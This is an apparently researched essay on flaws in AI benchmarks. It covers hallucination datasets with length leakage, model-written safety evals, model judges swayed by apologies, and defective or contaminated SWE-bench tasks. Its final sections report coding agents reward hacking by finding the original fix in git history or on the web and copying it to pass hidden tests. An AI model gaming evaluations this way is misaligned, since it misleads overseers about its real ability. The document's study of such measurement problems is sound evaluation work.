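Builders still have good reasons to collect questions this way. A random sample of ordinary questions would consist mostly of ones that every current model can answer, and paying experts to check thousands of those would be wasteful. Phang and colleagues found that both filtering and adversarial collection made tests harder for nearly all models, not only the one the builders had targeted. They consider both methods viable if researchers test a wide range of models and don't judge difficulty by the filter model's score. They also see a use for items that divide annotators, if evaluators collect more labels and score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

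There is also evidence that models learn something useful from the harder items. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered SNLI items and tested it on HANS, a dataset in which common cues such as shared words point to the wrong answer. On one of its three parts, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all 550,000 items and 19.6% after training on a random 182,000. This result supports filtering training data, but a filter that improves training can still make a test set unrepresentative.

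A difficult set works well for finding weaknesses, and a wrong answer to a sound question is a real failure however the question was chosen. But a score of 25% on HLE doesn't mean that a model can answer a quarter of expert questions. In the selection formula, a question's chance of being kept falls as models' chance of answering it correctly rises, so the score is deliberately lower than it would be on the full population of questions.

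A milder filter can reduce the damage. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024), a question counts as easy only if seven leading open models from different organizations all answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. The method keeps a random 10% of these easy questions, so that later users can notice if a new model fails on them, and removes the rest. It also removes near-duplicates and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone.

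| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Agreement between old and new rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.965 |

The last column is Kendall's tau for 29 models, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The rankings are nearly the same because a question that every strong model answers correctly does little to separate those models. HLE's rule is much stricter, since a correct answer from one model can be enough to remove a question.

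Gupta and colleagues also compared scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Filtering raised the correlation from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC but hardly changed it for the other two benchmarks, so it didn't reliably bring scores closer to what users prefer.

SMART filtering still concentrates questions with wrong answer keys. Gupta and colleagues tried to remove incorrect labels, but the results weren't good enough, and they warn that the share of errors may rise. The maximum share can be calculated from the table for an assumed starting error rate. If 5% of MMLU's answer keys were wrong and all of those questions survived filtering, they would make up 8.8% of the filtered set. For ARC, where the method removes more than two-thirds of the questions, the same assumptions give 16%.

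## Test items written and screened by models

Humanity's Last Exam needed questions from nearly 1,000 experts, but many teams now have one language model write their test items, a second screen them, and a third label them or grade the answers. Sometimes one model does all three jobs. A model's habits can affect the whole dataset, whereas a careless crowd worker affects only the items that worker writes.

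### Invented answers that are too long

Tests of *hallucination*, a model's tendency to make things up, need false answers as well as true ones. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 questions with correct answers from HotpotQA, an existing dataset. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, then picked the more plausible one.

In the example ChatGPT received, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". The instructions also limited false answers to about five words more than the right one, but ChatGPT often exceeded this limit. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. They credit Janiak and colleagues (2025) with documenting the problem first. Without access to the question, a simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer,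 such as its word count and number of negations, separates true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.973.

ChatGPT itself got only 62.59% right when it judged these answers one at a time. A detector trained on the data can easily learn to treat long answers as false, which a model without that training has no particular reason to do.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a hallucination detector on HaluEval that reached an F1 of 0.97 on the question-answering part. When they removed the source text it was meant to check answers against, F1 fell only to 0.96. They suggest that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers, which can be spotted without the source. A difference in length between true and false answers is a simpler explanation. The detector did need the source for summaries, where F1 fell from 0.96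 to 0.73 without it. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, the detector's AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing.

Chundru and Biswas then trained a small model to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones, and measured the result with their detector. The share of responses the detector flagged fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. On the question-answering part, this training also rewards short answers, which the detector probably tends to accept, so some of the improvement may come from shorter answers. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge that the training and the detector rely on the same data. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would help show how much length contributed.

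Other benchmarks can inherit the flaw. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 items, with their labels, from HaluEval's question-answering part, and on those items the six features give an AUC of 0.971. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes HaluBench's labels as human annotations, but in the HaluEval items an answer is labeled false because ChatGPT was instructed to write a false one. The same study kept only answers of at least three tokens, which left 9,616 items. Since HaluEval's true answers average 2.3 words, this rule probably removed many more true answers than false ones.

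*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter length limit. A Qwen model wrote false answers to 10,000 medical questions, and each was supposed to be within 10% of the true answer's length. Namjoo and colleagues' six features still gave an AUC of 0.821, and word count alone gave 0.710. If lengths vary a lot from question to question, a 10% difference is too small to explain the word-count result, so the model probably missed the limit often. A short script could count the words and reject answers outside the limit, but the other features would still leave some leakage.

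The Qwen model also chose which of four kinds of error to make in each item. It chose to misunderstand the question in 76% of the items and to invent evidence in only 0.5%. In the paper's example of the first kind, the question is whether vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A score on MedHallu may therefore depend more on noticing answers that don't address the question than on noticing invented facts.

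### The same instructions for people and models

In HaluEval, the true answers come from an older dataset and the false ones from ChatGPT, so any difference in style between the two sources reveals the label. Using one writer for every label avoids this, but the writer can still use different formulas for different labels.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave language models the same instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received. They checked the labels on 300 sentence pairs from each writer, then trained a classifier on each writer's hypotheses without the premises.

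| Writer | Labels the researchers agreed with | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels and the worst leakage. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Someone who checks one pair at a time will miss this repetition, because "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about two women hiking.

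The models also followed many of the crowd workers' patterns, such as using vaguer wording for entailed sentences. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of the crowd workers' own, so GPT-4 seems to have followed the same patterns more consistently. Some of the words that give away the label appear in the instructions, which may be where the models got them.

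### Safety questions written by a model

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used models to write questions about a model's own inclinations, such as whether it wants power or wealth. Their Advanced AI Risk dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of them. For the rest, researchers supplied example questions, a model wrote new ones one at a time, and a model, prompted separately, labeled which option showed the behavior being tested. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

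*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project from a training program for safety researchers, compared human-written and model-written questions. A model should respond similarly to both kinds if they measure the same tendency equally well, but GPT-3.5's results differed by an average of 14 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The largest gap was in Haiku's power-seeking score, which was 25% on human-written questions and 88% on model-written ones.

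That gap may be mostly a labeling error. The project also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed throughout. If the 88% comes from a reversed key, the real figure is 12%, and Haiku was slightly less power-seeking on the model-written questions. This error wouldn't explain the differences in other categories, and nearly all 16 categories showed statistically significant differences.

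Some answer options contained hints such as "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)". Some items had no question, and others appeared more than ten times. Every human-written item ended with "Answer:", but no model-written item did. Small formatting differences like this can change a model's response.

The human-written questions weren't clearly better. A model judge, GPT-4o mini, gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones and 7.5 for the examples by Perez and colleagues. The researchers then generated new questions with a more recent model and narrowed the gap in responses to two or three points. They had to tell the model which topics the human writers had covered to get the gap that small, so part of the original difference probably came from subject matter.

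### What refusals and filters leave out

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a harmful test prompt can look like one. Suppose the fraud team asks a model for 500 prompts about minor fraud, such as padded expense claims, and 500 about serious fraud, such as emptying a pensioner's bank account. If the model writes 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, the team gets 475 minor prompts and 200 serious ones, so serious fraud makes up about 30% of the prompts instead of the intended 50%.

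This can also bias comparisons between models. A tested model from the same family as the model that wrote the test items would probably refuse many of the missing requests, so leaving them out removes points it would have earned easily.

Refusals can affect screening too. In *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to give the most and the least power-seeking answer to each question, and did the same for the other categories. If the model couldn't do both, they discarded or revised the question. This is a good way to find confusing or mislabeled questions, but some questions failed because their highly unethical subject matter triggered a refusal. Claude models refused more often, especially on questions about manipulating people or spreading misinformation. The researchers suggest making one of the answer options a refusal, which lets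 a builder keep such questions.

A team could also sort its candidate prompts with a moderation classifier, a model that flags offensive or harmful text. If the team treats flagged prompts as harmful and the rest as harmless, it mislabels politely worded requests for help with fraud as harmless and innocent requests in rough language as harmful. The benchmark then gives higher scores to models that agree with the classifier, even where the classifier is wrong.

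A much cruder filter shows how uneven such errors can be. The builders of C4, a collection of web pages, deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what the list had removed and estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and census data.

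| Dialect of the page | Share that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Only 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed, and some discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

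C4 would have contained little African American English even without the word list, but the list made the shortage worse. Pages in this dialect make up 0.07% of the finished collection, and by the removal rates above they would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. A modern moderation classifier can use context, so its errors may be smaller or follow a different pattern. A team can find out by measuring the removal rate for each dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did, but only if it keeps the rejected items.

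### Apologies and other cues that sway model judges

Safety teams often use a model to judge which responses are safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 such judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics.

In one test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of that response. The copy might begin with an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, then continue with the same harmful text. The two versions are equally unsafe, so the right verdict is a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant calculated a net preference, the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original.

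The other test is closer to real use. The judge compared responses from two different models, first as written and then with the apology added to all of one model's responses. The researchers measured the change in that model's win rate and how much the order of the two responses affected the judge's choices.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in win rate from the apology | Change in win rate from the order |
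|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The 97 for GPT-4 Turbo means that it nearly always preferred the apology, but the preference may have been slight, since even a slight preference can decide the verdict when two texts are otherwise identical. The 15-point change is a better guide to the practical effect, and it is still large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. A model that apologizes before giving harmful instructions would look safer than one that gives the same instructions without apologizing.

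Longer wording, often considered a major source of bias, changed win rates by no more than about two points. Adding a fake source tended to make a response look less safe. Evaluators can largely cancel the effect of order by running each comparison both ways, but the effect of apologies has no equally simple fix.

A judge can agree with people and still have this problem. The judges matched the majority of human annotators in 62% to 71% of cases. Larger models agreed with them more often than smaller ones did but weren't consistently harder to sway. If most safe responses in a sample contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time.

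Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had panels of judges vote. The best panel combined three models, two of which had opposite biases about order. It was more reliable than most single judges, but apologies and order still influenced it. In the first test, nine of the 11 judges preferred the apology, so a majority vote will often preserve that bias. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current judges, but anyone can run the same two tests on newer models.

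Newer judges can also confuse categories. *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected gpt-oss-120b as a hallucination judge because it labeled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. The researchers had set the passing standards in advance, which made it harder to excuse a poor result. They replaced the judge with a specialized detector, Lynx-70B, and had GPT-5 review everything Lynx flagged. This review was necessary because only 36% to 57% of the flags were correct, depending on the version of the assistant.

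Models from different families can share a bias. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test, the preference for apologies appeared in four of the five families. *MAM-AI* therefore goes too far in concluding that the detector, GPT-5 and the models under evaluation share no blind spots because they came from different families.

### One model as writer and judge

If the same model writes a test and grades it, the two biases can add up. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this with translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Three models each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated every text. The table shows how many places higher, on average, a model ranked among the three on its own test than on the other models' tests.

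| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, separate software grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each of them ranked itself first. At most one of those rankings can be right.

Xu and colleagues asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, the languages they examined most closely, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than competing models did, which gave them an advantage even with an independent grader.

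*Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own answers the highest scores because they are better, rather than because it is biased. Xu and colleagues deal with this by comparing a model's ranking of itself with the rankings it gets from the other two models. Those rankings are a reasonable substitute for the truth, but the other two models have biases too. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they generate themselves.

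The effect is probably smaller in widely used languages, where models write more varied text. Xu and colleagues couldn't measure it well for translation in those languages, because all three models scored nearly perfectly. They recommend selecting more varied texts, which reduced the bias for some models more than others. They also consider a leading model reliable for comparing much weaker ones, since the differences in quality are then larger than the bias.

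### When human checks are enough

Models can write tests that nobody would pay people to write. Xu and colleagues note that human-made tests may not be feasible for some languages and specialist fields. Models can also cover many combinations of topic and setting. However, MedHallu's uneven mix of errors shows that builders have to ask for variety and check that they got it.

The case for automatic grading is even stronger. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses 4,950 prompts in the style of Perez and colleagues to test whether models agree with users too readily. Thirteen models answered each prompt in 275 different roles, giving about 17.7 million responses. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

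People can check a sample instead. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had three annotators label each of 300 responses, chosen to cover every model and type of situation. The model judge agreed with their majority label 81.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. A majority of three is more reliable than any one annotator, so it is easier to agree with. If the annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, a fourth would be expected to match the majority about 81% of the time. The judge was therefore about as good as one more annotator, which is a sound reason to use it for that task.

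A random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 1% of items. If the fault affects only 0.1% of items, the chance falls to 26%. Finding rare faults, such as stray hints, therefore requires a text search of the whole file.

Checking items one by one can confirm that the labels are right, but GPT-4's inference data would have passed such a check easily. Builders also need to test whether part of an item predicts its label across the whole dataset, and whether rewording alone changes their judge's verdict.

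Another option is to collect mistakes that models make without being told to. HaluEval has a smaller part made this way, with 5,000 ordinary requests and ChatGPT's responses. Three people labeled each response, and they found hallucinations in 977. This method avoids the contrast between human-written truths and falsehoods generated on request, but it costs more, and the labels are unbalanced. Always answering "no hallucination" would be right 80.5% of the time. None of the 11 models that Li and colleagues tested scored higher than that, so accuracy on this part is a poor measure of whether a model can recognize a hallucination.

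## Coding benchmarks harvested from software repositories

Coding benchmarks can avoid both model-written questions and model judges. Open-source projects keep public records of the bugs users reported, the code changes that fixed them, and the tests developers wrote to check each fix. A script can turn such a record into a benchmark problem and grade a model's answer by running the developers' tests.

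*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built this way. A model receives a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to change the code. Its code counts as correct if it passes *hidden tests*, which are automatic checks that the model doesn't see. SWE-bench and its two best-known successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, became standard measures of how well AI agents write software.

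### From 93,139 code changes to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues used twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called *issues*. A developer who wants to change the code submits a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

| Step | Pull requests left | Share of the previous step |
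|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected from the twelve projects | 93,139 | |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and edits a test file | 11,407 | 12% |
| Installs, runs, and makes at least one failing test pass | 2,294 | 20% |

The script finds linked issues by searching for phrases such as "fixes #24", and it counts any edited file with "test" in its path as a test file. It uses each pull request's edits to test files as the hidden tests and the remaining edits as the reference solution, or *gold patch*. The text of the linked issue becomes the task description.

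In the last step, the script runs the tests on the old code, applies the gold patch and runs them again. It keeps the task if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. A model has to make all of those tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The typical task has 51 tests that already passed.

Each rule has a good reason but excludes a particular kind of work. The linked issue provides the task description, but developers often tidy up code or agree on a change in conversation without opening an issue. The new tests are needed for grading, but requiring them excludes most changes to documentation and many to visual design, which are hard to test automatically. Requiring a test to go from failing to passing excludes changes that make a program faster or easier to read without changing its behavior.

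The installation requirement comes from the tooling. Old software depends on old versions of other software, and setting up each task by hand would have taken too long, so Jimenez and colleagues built one environment per release of each project. They discarded a task if any step of its run failed, which removed about half of the candidates.

A candidate's chance of being kept therefore varies a lot between projects. The last step kept 52% of the candidates from requests, a library for web connections, but 7% of those from pylint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. Django, a web framework, supplies 37% of the finished benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues publish these counts, so readers can at least reweight the projects.

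### Tests written for one change

Developers usually write a test alongside a fix, to confirm that the fix works and to catch the bug if it returns. They already know the names of the new functions and the wording of the error messages, so the test can safely depend on those details. A benchmark uses the same test to judge solutions that the developer did not anticipate. The test would then need to accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, and few developers have a reason to write a test like that.

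OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks in which this goes wrong.

The first, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that it ignored *type hints*, the notes Python programmers use to declare that a value should be, say, text. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the task description never mentions that name. If a model writes an equally good function called `read_type_hint`, Python can't load the test file, and every test in it fails.

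The second, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that finds whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. A user pointed out that it sometimes misses zero. For example, 0 is a fifth root of 17 × 17 when p is 17, because both 0 and 17 × 17 leave no remainder. A model can fix this by adding zero to the results in such cases. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and according to its summary, the function now also handles composite values of p, which are products of smaller numbers. The tests cover all three issues, although the task description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed tests for the other two.

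Neither task should exist in this form under the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe. They join the text of all the issues that a pull request resolves, and the sympy request lists three issues after the word "Fixes", so the task should contain the text of all three. They also discard tasks whose tests cause an import error on the old code, because a human developer couldn't reasonably guess the missing name. The old pylint code has no `get_annotation`, so the pylint tests should have caused that error. It isn't clear why the rules failed here, but a filter that a paper describes may not have worked on every item.

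### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first tried to remove tasks like these in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In an early review, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, described the new set's error rate as relatively low.

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

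| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behavior that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total flawed | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% figure describes tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Flawed tasks are overrepresented in such a group, just as wrong answer keys are in Humanity's Last Exam, so the figure is weak evidence about the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. It is safe to conclude only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed.

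The true share of flawed tasks is probably somewhat higher, because the audit excluded tasks that o3 passed every time. It would therefore have missed tasks whose tests accept almost anything, and tasks whose tests require a particular function name that o3 could reproduce. If 5% of the unaudited tasks had such flaws, the total would rise to about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Even the lower figure matters for a benchmark on which the best models score about 80%. If none of the 82 tasks were solvable, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The ranking of the leading models would then depend largely on how they did on defective tasks.

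### Solutions that models remember

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 defective tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One, django-14725, requires a new setting, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and then implemented it.

Overly strict tests increase the effect of contamination. A model that has seen the original fix can supply the exact name that a test requires, while a model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark, more than the progress of the previous six months. Contamination may not explain all of them, since a model can also guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

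OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 had the gold patch, so another model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't give away too much. All three models reproduced the fix or specific wording for some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, returned the corrected line of code and its line number. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

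Other researchers tested for memorization by withholding the code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models named the file that contained the bug with up to 76% accuracy from the issue text alone. This doesn't prove memorization, because an issue often mentions the feature at fault, and a model may guess the file name from that. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) makes a more informative comparison with other tasks. It reports that models, again without seeing the projects, were six times better at finding the edited files for Verified tasks than for tasks from other collections.

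In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked whether models did better on older tasks, which they could have memorized, and found little difference between tasks from before and after the start of that year. Claude 2, for instance, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the files that needed editing. But scores that low make an effect of memorization hard to detect, and developers have since had years to include the same public projects in their training data.

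OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix several known weaknesses of Verified. They point out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. The reference solutions in *SWE-Bench Pro* change 107 lines in four files on average. To reduce contamination, they took public code only from projects whose licenses make commercial reuse legally awkward, and bought private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, and most published scores are for these.

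They also knew that tests could reject good solutions, so they gave the model more information. People wrote a list of requirements for each task, based partly on what the tests check, and listed the names of any new functions and classes that the tests expect. In one task, the description proposes that the Open Library website look up books in Google Books when its usual sources fail. The requirements name the function that must do this, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in.

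This extra text made a large difference:

| Model | With requirements and names | With the description only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, which probably explains much of it. But the requirements also include some design decisions, so they may have helped models write better code. Engineers could separate the two effects by reading the solutions that failed without the requirements. Either way, the requirements narrow what the benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can work out what an unclear request means.

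The benchmark quickly became important outside software companies. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the scores on its public dashboard to inform discussions of AI safety. Errors in either direction are harmful for that purpose, because overly strict tests understate what a model can do and leaked answers overstate it.

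In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the code and investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. In a second review, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task.

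The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Both percentages are of all 731 tasks, so they avoid the problem with the 59.4% figure. Both counts could still miss broken tasks, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in depth. The two reviews aren't fully independent, because they covered the same flagged tasks and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

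Another audit reached a much lower number. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 119 tasks reported by users or the team's own reviewers, and corrected 102, or 14% of the benchmark. In 75 of these, the tests were too strict. The smaller starting pool explains part of the difference, and the team may also have set a higher bar for calling a task defective. The corrections modestly raised the scores of the two models with the clearest results: GLM-5.2 gained 2.2 points (16 tasks) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.8 points (six tasks).

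Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's audit. Deng and colleagues had conceded in their original paper that the tests may fail a correct solution, and that better graders would accept any valid one.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

According to OpenAI's audit, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is above the limit of around 70% that one might expect if about 30% of the tasks are broken.

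A broken task can be too easy. OpenAI's categories include tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the figure was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A strong model should pass these tasks, so they should be counted with the sound ones when calculating a limit on scores.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
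|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks with tests that are too lenient | about 30 | about 69 |
| Score for passing all of these | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Further tasks needed to reach 80.3% | about 26 | about 36 |

Lenient tests therefore explain much of the gap but not all of it. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass a few dozen tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model could pass some of these through luck or good judgment. For example, if every similar function in a project starts with `get_`, a model may well choose the name that the tests require. A model could also remember the original solution. OpenAI found less contamination than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how much of the benchmark is publicly available, lists 12 tasks whose content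 overlaps with a known collection of code. It also lists 234 with signs of public copies of unknown date, which may have appeared too late to be in any current model's training data.

Lenient tests affect more than this calculation. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review agents' pull requests that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this doesn't mean half the passing pull requests were wrong. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

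There is one more way to pass a broken task, which is to find the original solution and copy it.

### Answers left in the environment

Git, the tool programmers use to track changes, stores every past version of a project. Jimenez and colleagues copied the twelve projects with their full history so that later changes on GitHub couldn't break the benchmark. To set up a task, the software switches the copy back to the version from before the fix. The later versions stay in the same folder, and one git command lists them.

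In 2025 users noticed agents searching a repository's full history, finding the later commit that fixed the bug they had been assigned, and applying the same change. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had believed their code removed the later history. They said that only recent models had begun to exploit the flaw and that it affected a tiny fraction of runs, an estimate based on a quick preliminary search. The team released corrected environments.

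The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026), from the AI company Poolside, described the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used as vulnerable through either git history or web search. Poolside repaired its own copies and sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, also used a modified SWE-Bench Pro environment to keep answers out of the git logs. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that two published scores for "SWE-Bench Pro" may come from different tests.

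The most detailed measurement comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a model to review the records of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 731 public tasks. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the git history in 9%. Jain then closed both routes by removing the history until scoring and blocking internet access except for software packages.

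| Model | Standard environment | Strict environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor had little to gain from publishing Composer 2.5's result, because the model is its own. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

Counting how often an agent copies overstates how much its score depends on copying. According to Jain's audit, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions, about 400 tasks, used a fix that the agent had looked up. When lookup became impossible, it solved about 103 fewer tasks, so it apparently solved most of the others without help. Some of that drop may also have a legitimate cause, because an agent without web access can't read documentation.

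The strict score of 73.0% also fits the earlier calculation, since it is just under the limit of about 75%. This could be a coincidence, because Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have solved nearly every sound task. In the standard environment, it passed about 86 more tasks than the limit allows. A score well above 75% on the unrepaired benchmark is a reason to read the agent's records.

Leaked answers can change rankings, because only some models search for them. When Zheng and colleagues sealed the environment in a similar way and also hid leftover answer files, GLM-5.2's score fell from 78.8% to 57.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 50.0% to 49.1%. This narrowed the gap between them from 29 points to eight. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Jain found that Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about three points in the standard environment and trailed it by more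 than four in the strict one.

Most bugs that a company wants fixed have no published solution, so a score that depends on finding one poorly predicts how an agent will do on them. Still, many programmers would search the web for an existing fix, which might save hours in real work, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow agents to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because of copied solutions before OpenAI withdrew its support.

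### Memory, time and chance

A coding agent installs software and runs tests inside a *container*, an isolated environment with fixed limits on memory and processing power. If these limits are too low, the container can crash during a step that would have worked on a larger machine, and the task counts as failed.

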